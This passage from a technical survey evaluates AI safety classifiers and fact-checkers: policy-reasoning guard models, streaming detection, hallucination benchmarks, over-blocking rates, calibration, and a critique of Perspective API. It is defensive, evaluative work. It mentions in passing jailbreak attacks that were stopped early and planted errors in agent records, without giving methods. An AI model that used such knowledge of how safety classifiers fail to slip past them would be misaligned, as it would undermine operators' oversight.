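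Qwen3Guard offers a simpler control. Its strict mode treats "controversial" texts as unsafe and its loose mode treats them as safe.

### Models that reason over the operator's policy

Llama Guard can take a new policy, but its training centred on one set of categories. Newer models are built for policies that operators write themselves, and they can reason in text before giving a verdict. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Its documentation in a mozilla.ai toolkit, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes a setup where the policy is the system message and the text to judge is the user message. The model writes its reasoning and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the toolkit can't find a verdict, it treats the text as a violation.

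NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a smaller model that reads the policy, the user's prompt and the assistant's answer, then labels the prompt and the answer separately. Operators can turn off its reasoning to make it faster. One sample policy forbids financial investment advice, which a toxicity detector would not flag.

The training labels for these models are judgments of text under a policy. NVIDIA started with an existing labelled dataset, had a larger model write explanations for the labels, and trained on one-sentence versions of those explanations. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding consistent judgments on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI can update a policy faster than it can retrain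 a classifier, but the reasoning takes more computing power and time.

For the student's assistant, an operator could give the detector a rule that covers this case: "An answer may quote a slur to explain its meaning or history. It must not direct a slur at anyone." The detector would also need the student's question. The mozilla.ai toolkit has no separate field for the question, so the developer has to paste the conversation into the text being checked. Even with the rule and the question, the detector can misapply the rule, and NVIDIA warns that its model may do worse on very specific policies.

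gpt-oss-safeguard gives a verdict without a score, so an operator who wants fewer flags has no threshold to adjust and has to rewrite the policy and test it again. Applying several policies at once is harder still. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, an answer counted as correct only if the model's labels matched under every policy supplied. The safeguard models beat the larger gpt-5-thinking on this test. Developers can start from ready-made policies that OpenAI publishes, such as the set for teenage users in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

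### A fast classifier before a slow judge

Running a reasoning model on every answer would be slow and costly, so some operators run a fast classifier first. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, high-recall classifiers pick out content on these subjects, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. The system is among the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

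The fast classifier needs a low threshold because the judge receives only the answers it flags. False alarms matter less at this stage, since the judge can clear them. With the answer about the novel, for example, the classifier flags the slur, and the judge, given the question and a rule about quotation, lets the answer through.

OpenAI's first stage chooses which answers to send to the judge by their subject. An operator could instead use the classifier's score, passing answers below 0.2, blocking those above 0.95, and sending only the rest to the judge. That would save more computing power, but the judge would not catch the classifier's mistakes at either extreme. If the classifier gave the slur explanation 0.97, the student would never see an answer that the judge would have approved.

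The first stage can use a model's hidden states instead of its text. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work that runs activation probes on these states to decide which cases need a check that takes more compute.

### Checking an answer while it streams

Most guard models are designed to check finished answers. To use one on a streamed answer, the software has to resubmit the text so far at regular intervals. Each check starts again from the beginning, so checking a 320-token answer every 32 tokens means processing 1,760 tokens.

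The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming detector. A small classifier attached to the model's last layer labels each token as it arrives, without reprocessing the earlier ones.

Training the Qwen team's detector required labels showing where an answer becomes unsafe, and people often disagree about the exact word. The team cut unsafe answers off after each token and had several models continue them. They looked for the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge model classified the text up to that point as unsafe. They gave that token and everything after it the original answer's label.

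*NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for evaluating streaming detectors, under which an answer counts as unsafe if the detector triggers at any point. A long answer therefore gives many chances for a false alarm. Qwen3Guard's streaming version reduces this risk by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. Its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that checks whole answers. In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. It did less well when the text included a model's reasoning before the answer, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

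Better classifiers can't remove all of this uncertainty. Huang and colleagues point out that the same opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. The reply to the student starts with the slur, so after two or three words even a perfect classifier couldn't tell whether a definition or an insult was coming.

ProbGuard estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to become unsafe. Its training target for each opening is the share of 16 generated continuations that a judge model considered unsafe. ProbGuard also uses the probabilities of words the assistant could have written but didn't. It held the success rate of six jailbreak methods to 1% or less after only ten tokens. Those attacks all used harmful requests, so the figure doesn't measure how many good answers such early stopping would cut off.

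### From rude language to a list of harms

Perspective's categories suit comment sections, where the main problem is how people treat each other. An assistant can also do harm by giving people information, however politely. Llama Guard's policy therefore covers weapons, drugs and criminal planning as well as hate, sexual content and self-harm. Even a kind reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves violates the policy if it doesn't link to health resources, and a measure of rudeness would not detect that violation.

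Detectors' lists of categories have kept growing. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) reports that the moderation service behind Mistral's Le Chat assistant has categories for health, finance, law and personal data. NVIDIA's list has 22 categories, including copyright and "unauthorized advice". In *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for these detectors, hate speech is one of 11 categories, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

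A detector that does well on one of these targets may be useless on another. Inan and colleagues tested three detectors on Meta's labelled answers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. The guessing column is an estimate based on the share of bad answers in Meta's full dataset.

| Category of answer | Guessing | Perspective API | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard |
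|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.558 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.666 | 0.943 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.716 |
| Controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.067 | 0.922 |

The two older services had no category for weapons or drugs and did about as well as guessing on them. Llama Guard also had an advantage because its test labels came from the same team and policy as its training data. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 0.847 overall, slightly below the OpenAI endpoint's 0.856. Markov and colleagues had found the same kind of advantage earlier. Their model beat Perspective on text labelled with OpenAI's categories, but Perspective did better on most of the labels in Jigsaw's comment data.

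Matching categories by name doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) tried to fit three detectors to one shared list and could use 12 of Perspective's 16 categories, 15 of OpenAI's 18 and only 5 of the 11 in Llama Guard 2. Categories with the same name can also cover different content. The largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 81.3 on OpenAI's test prompts in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On NVIDIA's Aegis prompts, it scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

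The same detector can get very different scores on the same test set. Google reported an F1 of 0.805 for the largest ShieldGemma model on OpenAI's test set, while Padhi and colleagues reported 0.227. Google gave the model the test set's own category definitions and chose the best threshold. Padhi and colleagues took the model's "Yes" or "No" as final and gave it only the policy on dangerous content, so it had no rule against most of the sexual and hateful text it was supposed to flag.

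## Benchmark tests of fact-checkers

Researchers test a fact-checker by giving it labeled statements and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. The labels may come from people or from other models, and in some tests the researchers insert the errors themselves, so they know where each one is. A score is hard to interpret without knowing where the labels came from.

### Agreement with people

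The early tests compared automated fact-checkers with human verdicts. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, then compared automated versions of FActScore with the freelancers' verdicts. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims for three AI products, as scored by people, by the two best automated versions, and by random guessing.

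| Scored by | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Small Llama model plus a word-probability test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The paper reports an error rate below 2%, which overstates the checker's accuracy. The figure is the difference between the checker's average score and the human average, and it requires using the Llama version of the checker for the first two products and the ChatGPT version for the third. An operator without human scores would not know which version to pick. On ChatGPT's biographies, random verdicts came within 8.3 points of the human score, and the ChatGPT version of the checker came within 6.8.

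A fact-checker's average can also look accurate because its mistakes cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the Llama version did, but most of its mistakes were to accept claims that Wikipedia did not support. The Llama version made more mistakes in both directions, and these offset each other enough to bring its average closer to the correct one. ChatGPT would still be the better choice for a filter, which acts on individual claims.

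*Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SAFE, compares SAFE's verdicts on individual facts with those of crowd workers. The two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 facts. A re-examination of 100 randomly chosen disagreements found SAFE right in 76 of them. If those cases are typical, SAFE was right and the crowd workers wrong on about 21% of all the facts, so much of the disagreement came from the crowd workers' errors. The re-examination covered only disagreements, though, so it could not find facts that both got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 report later gave an agreement rate of 75% for its own grader.

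### HaluCheck and its planted errors

In November 2026, Qiu, Liu and colleagues published a much larger test, HaluCheck, in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. It contains about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese, each with a correct text and a copy with errors planted in it. For the factual part, three language models rewrote Wikipedia passages and question-and-answer data by moving a fact from one person or place to another, changing a number or date, or inventing a detail. The researchers kept a rewrite only if all three models rated it highly enough.

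The other part uses records of AI agents at work, with their plans, tool calls and results. The models changed one step in these records. In one, a database returns 5 as an author's ID and the agent then reports 8. Judging these records takes no outside knowledge, because they contain the evidence.

Fourteen models then judged a balanced sample of correct and corrupted texts. They could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point, so a model that always said "uncertain" would score 50%, the same as one that guessed. The main test gave them no web search, so the factual scores depend heavily on what each model remembers. These are some of the English results:

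| Model | Detection accuracy | Answered "uncertain" | Locating the error (F1) | Correcting a located error | Accuracy on agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 47.0% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% | 63.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 42.6% | 57.2% | 70.7% |
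| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 52.8% |

Locating an error was harder than detecting that there was one. This matters for products that rewrite flagged answers, because a model that flags a paragraph but picks out the wrong words will change a true statement. GPT-5.4 repaired only 64% of the errors it located, and it failed to locate many others.

The half-point rule makes some scores misleading. GPT-5 Mini scored much lower than GPT-5.4 because it answered "uncertain" on more than half the texts. With the half points removed, GPT-5 Mini was right in about 84% of the verdicts it gave, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.4. An operator who could send the uncertain cases to a slower checker might prefer GPT-5 Mini.

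A separate set of texts described people, places and customs that do not exist. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro called only about 7% of the English texts false and answered "uncertain" on 93%, while Gemini 3 Flash called about 88% false. Answering "uncertain" is easier to defend, since a model cannot know every obscure town, but a filter that acted only on Gemini 3.1 Pro's definite verdicts would let nearly all of the English texts through.

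On the Chinese agent records, the best model reached 64.6% accuracy, and the other 13 scored between 45% and 55%, about the same as guessing. Faulty test items may explain part of these low scores. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 16% of the planted changes in the Chinese agent records were invalid, compared with about 2% in the factual texts.

Qiu and colleagues tried to improve detection with reasoning, web search and fine-tuning. Across five Qwen3 models, reasoning and search both helped on average with factual texts. Reasoning let a model detect, for instance, that a passage had put LG's webOS software on a Samsung television. Search generally helped more than reasoning, especially for weaker models, but some of those still did worse with search than the top models did without it. Fine-tuning two of the Qwen3 models on 5,000 HaluCheck examples raised their HaluCheck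 scores. On other researchers' tests, the tuned models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records, so they had partly learned what HaluCheck's errors look like.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. For factual text, the researchers addressed this concern reasonably well by running the same 14 models on 400 examples from other hallucination datasets. Accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For English agent records the correlation was only 0.17, so a model's accuracy on planted errors in those records does little to predict how well it would catch an agent's natural mistakes.

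In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a newer, stronger model, gpt-6-sol, on 9,852 items from six datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed. With no source to consult, gpt-6-sol scored 81.6% on statements that contradict known facts and 82.1% on invented ones. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with HaluCheck, but the newer model clearly had not solved the problem.

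### Whether the answer keys can be trusted

Many tests of hallucination detectors use trivia questions with short stored answers. A program compares a model's answer to each question with the stored one, and the result becomes the label that detectors have to predict. Suppose the stored answer to "Who built the Tarn Head lighthouse?" is "Ellen Marsh", and a model correctly replies that Ellen Marsh built it in 1871. A strict comparison will label the reply a hallucination because the date is not in the stored answer.

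In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand, looking facts up when the stored answer was not enough to decide the label. They compared the usual automatic labelling methods with these human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81.

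Word overlap did badly. ROUGE-L, a common measure based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, reached only 0.35 to 0.47. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, because a long answer shares few words with a two-word answer key. Published detector studies have used thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5, which would probably label many correct answers of this length as hallucinations.

Language models can do worse than word overlap when given the wrong instructions. When GPT-5.4 was told to apply a standard close to "flag whatever the stored answer doesn't support", it flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from one of the small models. When told to flag only contradictions and false details, it flagged 40. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.7's flags only from 28 to 24, apparently because it had interpreted the first instruction more sensibly. Removing the extra details from the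 answers also cut false alarms from 53% to 23% of correct answers, which is good evidence that true additions were causing many of the false alarms.

This affects detector results that many people now take for granted. Valjakka and colleagues point out that the best-known study of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to judge whether its sentence-length answers meant the same as the expected answer. They also cite *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025), part of a line of work warning that automatic scoring can overstate progress or rank methods in the wrong order. A detector that learns to flag long answers could score well against such automatic labels without detecting anything false.

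Answer keys written by models have a related weakness. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight models on whether a cited web page supports a claim, using labels written by a panel of six language models. A tested model that makes the same mistake as the panel is scored as correct.

Even when a benchmark's answer key is correct, patterns in the wording of its claims can reveal the answers. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, trained a classifier on climate claims from social media without showing it any evidence. It chose correctly among "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" 62% of the time, more often than the systems that looked up evidence. It had presumably learned which wording goes with which label, which would be useless on a new subject.

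### Grounding checkers and activation probes

Short answers are often easier to check when the fact-checker is given a document containing the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested Vectara's HHEM on question-answering items and found that it caught 67% of the bad answers and passed 87% of the good ones. On summaries, it caught 32% of the bad ones and passed 79% of the good ones, for an accuracy of 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

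These errors can affect other published figures. *GauntletScore* (2026) quotes Vectara's leaderboard of October 2026, which gave the latest models from four leading developers hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as the share of summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5. In their test, HHEM flagged 21% of good summaries, so a model that never hallucinated could have had a rate of 21%. Vectara's current checker may be better than the one they tested, but the rates still depend on its accuracy.

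Liu and colleagues ran gpt-6-sol and five cheaper "decision models", which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of writing text, on 2,675 answers that people had checked against source documents. Gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but gpt-6-sol missed 6% of the bad answers and flagged 29% of the good ones, while pplx missed 32% and flagged 3%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were bad, gpt-6-sol would catch 47 of them and wrongly flag about 274 good answers, while pplx would catch 34 and wrongly flag about 30. Few operators could use a filter that blocked more than a quarter of their good answers. Running the whole set cost 9 cents with pplx and about $11 with gpt-6-sol.

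The models' stated confidence does not fix this. Across all the error types, gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its verdicts a probability of 90% or more, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Asking a second decision model about only the cases where pplx was least sure worked better, reaching 84.6% on the document-based answers at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost.

Detectors that use no documents must rely on signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or fixing hallucinations, using two open models. They first sorted the models' wrong answers by asking each question again in up to 30 wordings and with different settings. If any version produced the right answer, the model had the knowledge but had failed to use it. If none did and the model never expressed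 doubt, they called the error a confabulation.

The methods were best at flagging wrong answers in which the model had already said it was unsure, where readers least need help. When the prompt invited the models to say "I don't know", the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed on average half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between detectors. Of the uncertainty-based methods, those that read hidden states, as activation probes do, detected confabulations best. But only four of the methods read hidden states, and the models had 8 and 12 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well probes work on the largest assistants.

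### Finding the right evidence

A web-searching fact-checker can fail at the search step, before it judges a claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from AI answers to Japanese questions about misleading social media posts, comparing each claim with a fixed set of web pages. Six models then had to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

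When the models received the exact passage that settled a claim, their F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. When they had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten pages, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 barely fell, while those of most of the smaller models fell much further.

All six models did worse on the most important claims, those that directly answered the user's question. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of these, compared with 77% of background details. Background details outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so an overall score mostly reflects the less important claims.

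A fact-checker may be less accurate with a poor search tool than with none. Usmanova and colleagues had Llama models judge climate claims from social media, first with the claims alone and then with passages from a keyword search. The passages made the models less accurate. Replacing them with the correct passages raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model.

### How fact-checkers go wrong

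One HaluCheck passage about the song "There! I've Said It Again" gives a run of 28 weeks instead of 29 and a record number that is off by one. Neither figure looks wrong. Across the 14 models, recall was 82% for passages with subtle errors and 88% for passages with obvious ones. The 82% probably overstates how well the models detect small changes to numbers, because the passage about the song also contains four other planted errors, including an invented magazine citation. Detecting any of them would have been enough to flag the passage, whereas a wrong number may be the only error in a real answer.

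A fact-checker can label a true claim "unsupported" because it did not find the evidence. Min and colleagues found this error in the labelling of a statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The people who labelled it had looked on his Wikipedia page, as a search tool would, but Wikipedia mentions the job only on the newspaper's page. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much this problem can distort a score. It reports a check of a sample of claims from encyclopedia articles that three models had written from memory. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only about 1%, and could not settle 30.5%. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" would flag nearly a third of them.

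Fact-checkers can err when their sources are wrong. PerplexityAI credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for his first film as director, *Kick*. Wikipedia's text said the same, citing a news article that did not support the claim, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. A checker would pass the claim if it retrieved the text and reject it if it retrieved the table. Outdated sources can cause similar errors. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app.

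**Claims distorted by splitting.** Splitting an answer into separate claims can turn a true sentence into a false claim. For example, a true sentence about Tarn Head being the first electric lighthouse in the county was cut down to the false claim that it was "the first lighthouse in the county". Benchmarks tend to hide this error. Niwa and colleagues split answers automatically, then dropped 20 claims that all three annotators found malformed or impossible to interpret. This was reasonable for testing how well checkers judge claims, but a deployed checker would have had to give a verdict on all 20.

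Niwa and colleagues also showed the models the full answer that each claim came from, and told them to use it only to understand the claim. The share of claims that LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the model was also given the passage needed to decide each case. The other three open models also became much less accurate, while the two commercial models changed little. A checker that is given the full answer to help it interpret a claim, such as one containing a pronoun, may therefore accept the text it is supposed to check.

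### What the tests leave out

Benchmark items are easier to judge than live traffic. Niwa and colleagues left out the 9% of claims that no evidence could settle, such as opinions, and supplied the candidate pages in advance. A live checker has to handle such claims and run its own searches while the user waits. The share of bad answers also differs. It was 35% in the document-based set that Liu and colleagues used, but an operator rarely knows the share in its own traffic, and so cannot work out from a benchmark how many flags will be right.

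A good score on one subject does not reliably carry over to another. Of the systems Usmanova and colleagues tested on biomedical claims, the best had an F1 score of 0.70 on those claims and 0.31 on climate claims from social media. People ask a general assistant about both subjects, so an operator who wanted to use a different checker for each would first have to identify what each question is about.

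Finally, these tests measure only the fact-checkers' verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested their combinations of models by replaying stored verdicts on finished texts, with no user waiting, and they recommend trying the combinations in live use. A benchmark can count a flagged dosage error as a success without showing whether a patient would have seen the warning or what the assistant would have written instead.

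## Benchmark tests and outside audits of toxic-language detectors

People can look up a date, but they often disagree about whether a remark is abusive. The results of testing a toxic-language detector therefore depend even more on who wrote the labels than the results of testing a fact-checker do. Benchmarks compare a detector's output with one set of labels and give an overall score. Outside audits, in which researchers test a detector without its maker's help, have revealed more about whose words it misclassifies.

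### Scores on users' prompts

Artificial Analysis ran its 2026 comparison with NVIDIA on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. Most (5,083) come from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real people typed into a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. Human labellers marked about 7% of these as toxic. Another 1,699 come from WildGuardTest, which is partly synthetic. The last 450 come from XSTest, a hand-written set for detecting over-blocking. It contains 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts.

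The firm did not score the labelled answers that WildGuardTest also contains, so its results apply only to filters for incoming messages.

Some models caught more unsafe prompts and blocked more safe ones, while others did less of both. The firm's headline F1 score depends partly on the share of unsafe prompts in each set. A guard model that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of about 0.83 on XSTest but 0.51 on ToxicChat, where a much larger share of prompts are safe and can be flagged by mistake. The firm gave the three sets equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts counted as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

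The models were also tested under different policies. Artificial Analysis wrote its own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, with exemptions for education, news and fiction, while most of the others used their vendors' categories. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four kinds of harm its maker advertises. A low score for one of these three models may reflect the policy as much as the model.

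### Scores on answers

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 existing guard models on answers as well as prompts. The researchers were introducing a competing model, LLaDA-Guard, so they had an interest in finding faults in the others, but their model's average F1 was less than a tenth of a point higher than WildGuard's. The table gives results for six of the existing models. The last column shows the share of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", that each model let through.

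| Guard model | ToxicChat prompts (F1) | BeaverTails answers (F1) | XSTest answers (F1) | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 80.2% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 73.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 67.8 | 90.4 | 94.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30.2 | 28.5 | 34.9 | 98.0% |

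WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did well on answers but wrongly flagged a fifth or more of the harmless prompts. The two Llama Guard models rarely flagged harmless prompts, but they did much worse on BeaverTails. ShieldGemma 27B let almost everything through, including most of the harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 scored 90 on one set of answers and 68 on another, so a detector's score on answers depends heavily on which ones the testers chose.

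A guard model that reads the user's question can be misled by it when judging the answer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers first with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe questions, the share of answers flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The researchers considered the answers safe in both pairings, although a short answer's meaning can depend on the question. A guard model may therefore block an assistant's good response to a hostile question because of what the user wrote. ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, hardly changed their verdicts.

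Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tried to improve the labels. They combined material from nine datasets into GuardZoo, which has 32,460 samples, including prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work. Three language models relabelled every sample using one list of 15 harms. When all three agreed on both the verdict and the category, the researchers kept that label, as they did for 20,133 samples. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but people decided only the other 12,327 labels (38%). People reviewed the disputed cases, where human judgment was most useful, but nobody would have caught a case where all three models made the same mistake.

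Nine guard models tested without extra training classified between 45% and 77% of GuardZoo's test samples correctly. Size didn't help much. ShieldGemma scored 52% with 27 billion parameters and 68% with 2 billion. Training on GuardZoo raised accuracy to between 87% and 89%, but much of the gain disappeared on sources the researchers had left out of the training data. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 on unsafe samples fell from 91 to 37 when it was tested on ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set. Unsafe samples are scarce in ToxicChat, which lowers any model's F1, but Llama Guard 3's F1 fell only to 66 after the same training.

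Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, found much larger gaps between products. They collected rules from more than 150 policy documents, covering areas such as social media, finance and education. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subjects. These are some of the recall figures:

| Detector | Social media messages | Finance |
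|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% |

The finance figures are a little unfair to the two commercial services, since a request for help with insider trading contains no abuse. Social media messages are a fairer test, and the services still missed more than 85% of the violations there. Across all 19 detectors, Kang and colleagues found that misses were generally a bigger problem than false alarms. Newer versions of a product often covered more kinds of risk but were worse at detecting some common ones.

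### Calibration error

Operators who set a threshold, or send only uncertain cases to a person, need scores that match real frequencies. Expected calibration error measures how far they fall short. The tester sorts a detector's verdicts into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

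Here n is the total number of verdicts and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a detector gives 600 verdicts with 95% average confidence and 85% accuracy, and 400 with 70% average confidence and 65% accuracy. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Lek and colleagues tested 12 existing models on seven test sets. The models' average errors ranged from 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8 for the smallest Granite Guardian. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, 8.75 points, slightly below Llama Guard 3's.

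The averages don't show how widely the error varied between test sets. Llama Guard 3's error was 2.5 points on XSTest answers and 26.6 on BeaverTails answers, and Qwen3Guard 8B's ranged from 3.2 to 26.9. Scores that an operator corrects using one kind of text may still be wrong for another.

A poorly calibrated detector can perform badly at a given threshold even if it ranks answers well. On one set of answers, ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranked unsafe answers above safe ones. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26, which implies that it caught about 15% of the unsafe answers and scored the rest below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught many more, but the operator would need labelled examples from its own traffic to choose one.

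### The review of Perspective API

No detector has had more outside scrutiny than Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective against other detectors or human labels, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Much of this research therefore used Perspective's score as its definition of toxicity.

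The reviewers first criticize Perspective for ignoring context. It scores text without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so the same words get the same score whether friends or enemies exchange them. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit its documentation doesn't mention, so an insult near the end of an assistant's several-paragraph answer would not affect the score.

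Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotation instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either criterion, so the detector learned a broader definition than the one its users read. The second criterion is also questionable, because Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there.

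The scores are easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial sample in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for that sample, so the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds become 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21 to 1, a probability of about 17%. Many researchers nevertheless picked a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting it, and treated everything above it as toxic.

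Jigsaw updated its toxicity detector without version numbers that researchers could cite. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test whether language models continue them abusively. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a well-known benchmark, though none of the models had changed. Updating the detector was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change, but researchers had no way to keep using the old version.

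Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to score the finished model's toxicity. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in African-American English, the filter removes them, so the model learns less of the dialect and writes it less often. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's sentences, and the model gets a better toxicity score because of the original mistake. Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's labels and tested them against its scores, so copying Perspective's errors improved a classifier's results.

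Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, citing falling demand for a separate tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After it closes, nobody will be able to rescore old data or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which preserves some of the record but can't be used to score new text. They doubt that the obvious replacements solve the problem. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open guard model, but its verdicts depend on a written policy, and few people carefully track changes to these policies.

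Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and had more documentation than most commercial rivals. When it gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score in Jigsaw's own early tests, Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to address it. Perspective also did better than academic hate-speech models on real-world posts, although all of them did badly. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well documented, and that closed competitors may be worse.

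Some of the blame belongs to researchers who used the detector for purposes it wasn't designed for. One study the reviewers cite compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, and found a best possible F1 of 0.33. Rudeness overlaps with political incivility, but a detector built for rudeness measures political incivility poorly.

### Which posts the commercial services misjudge

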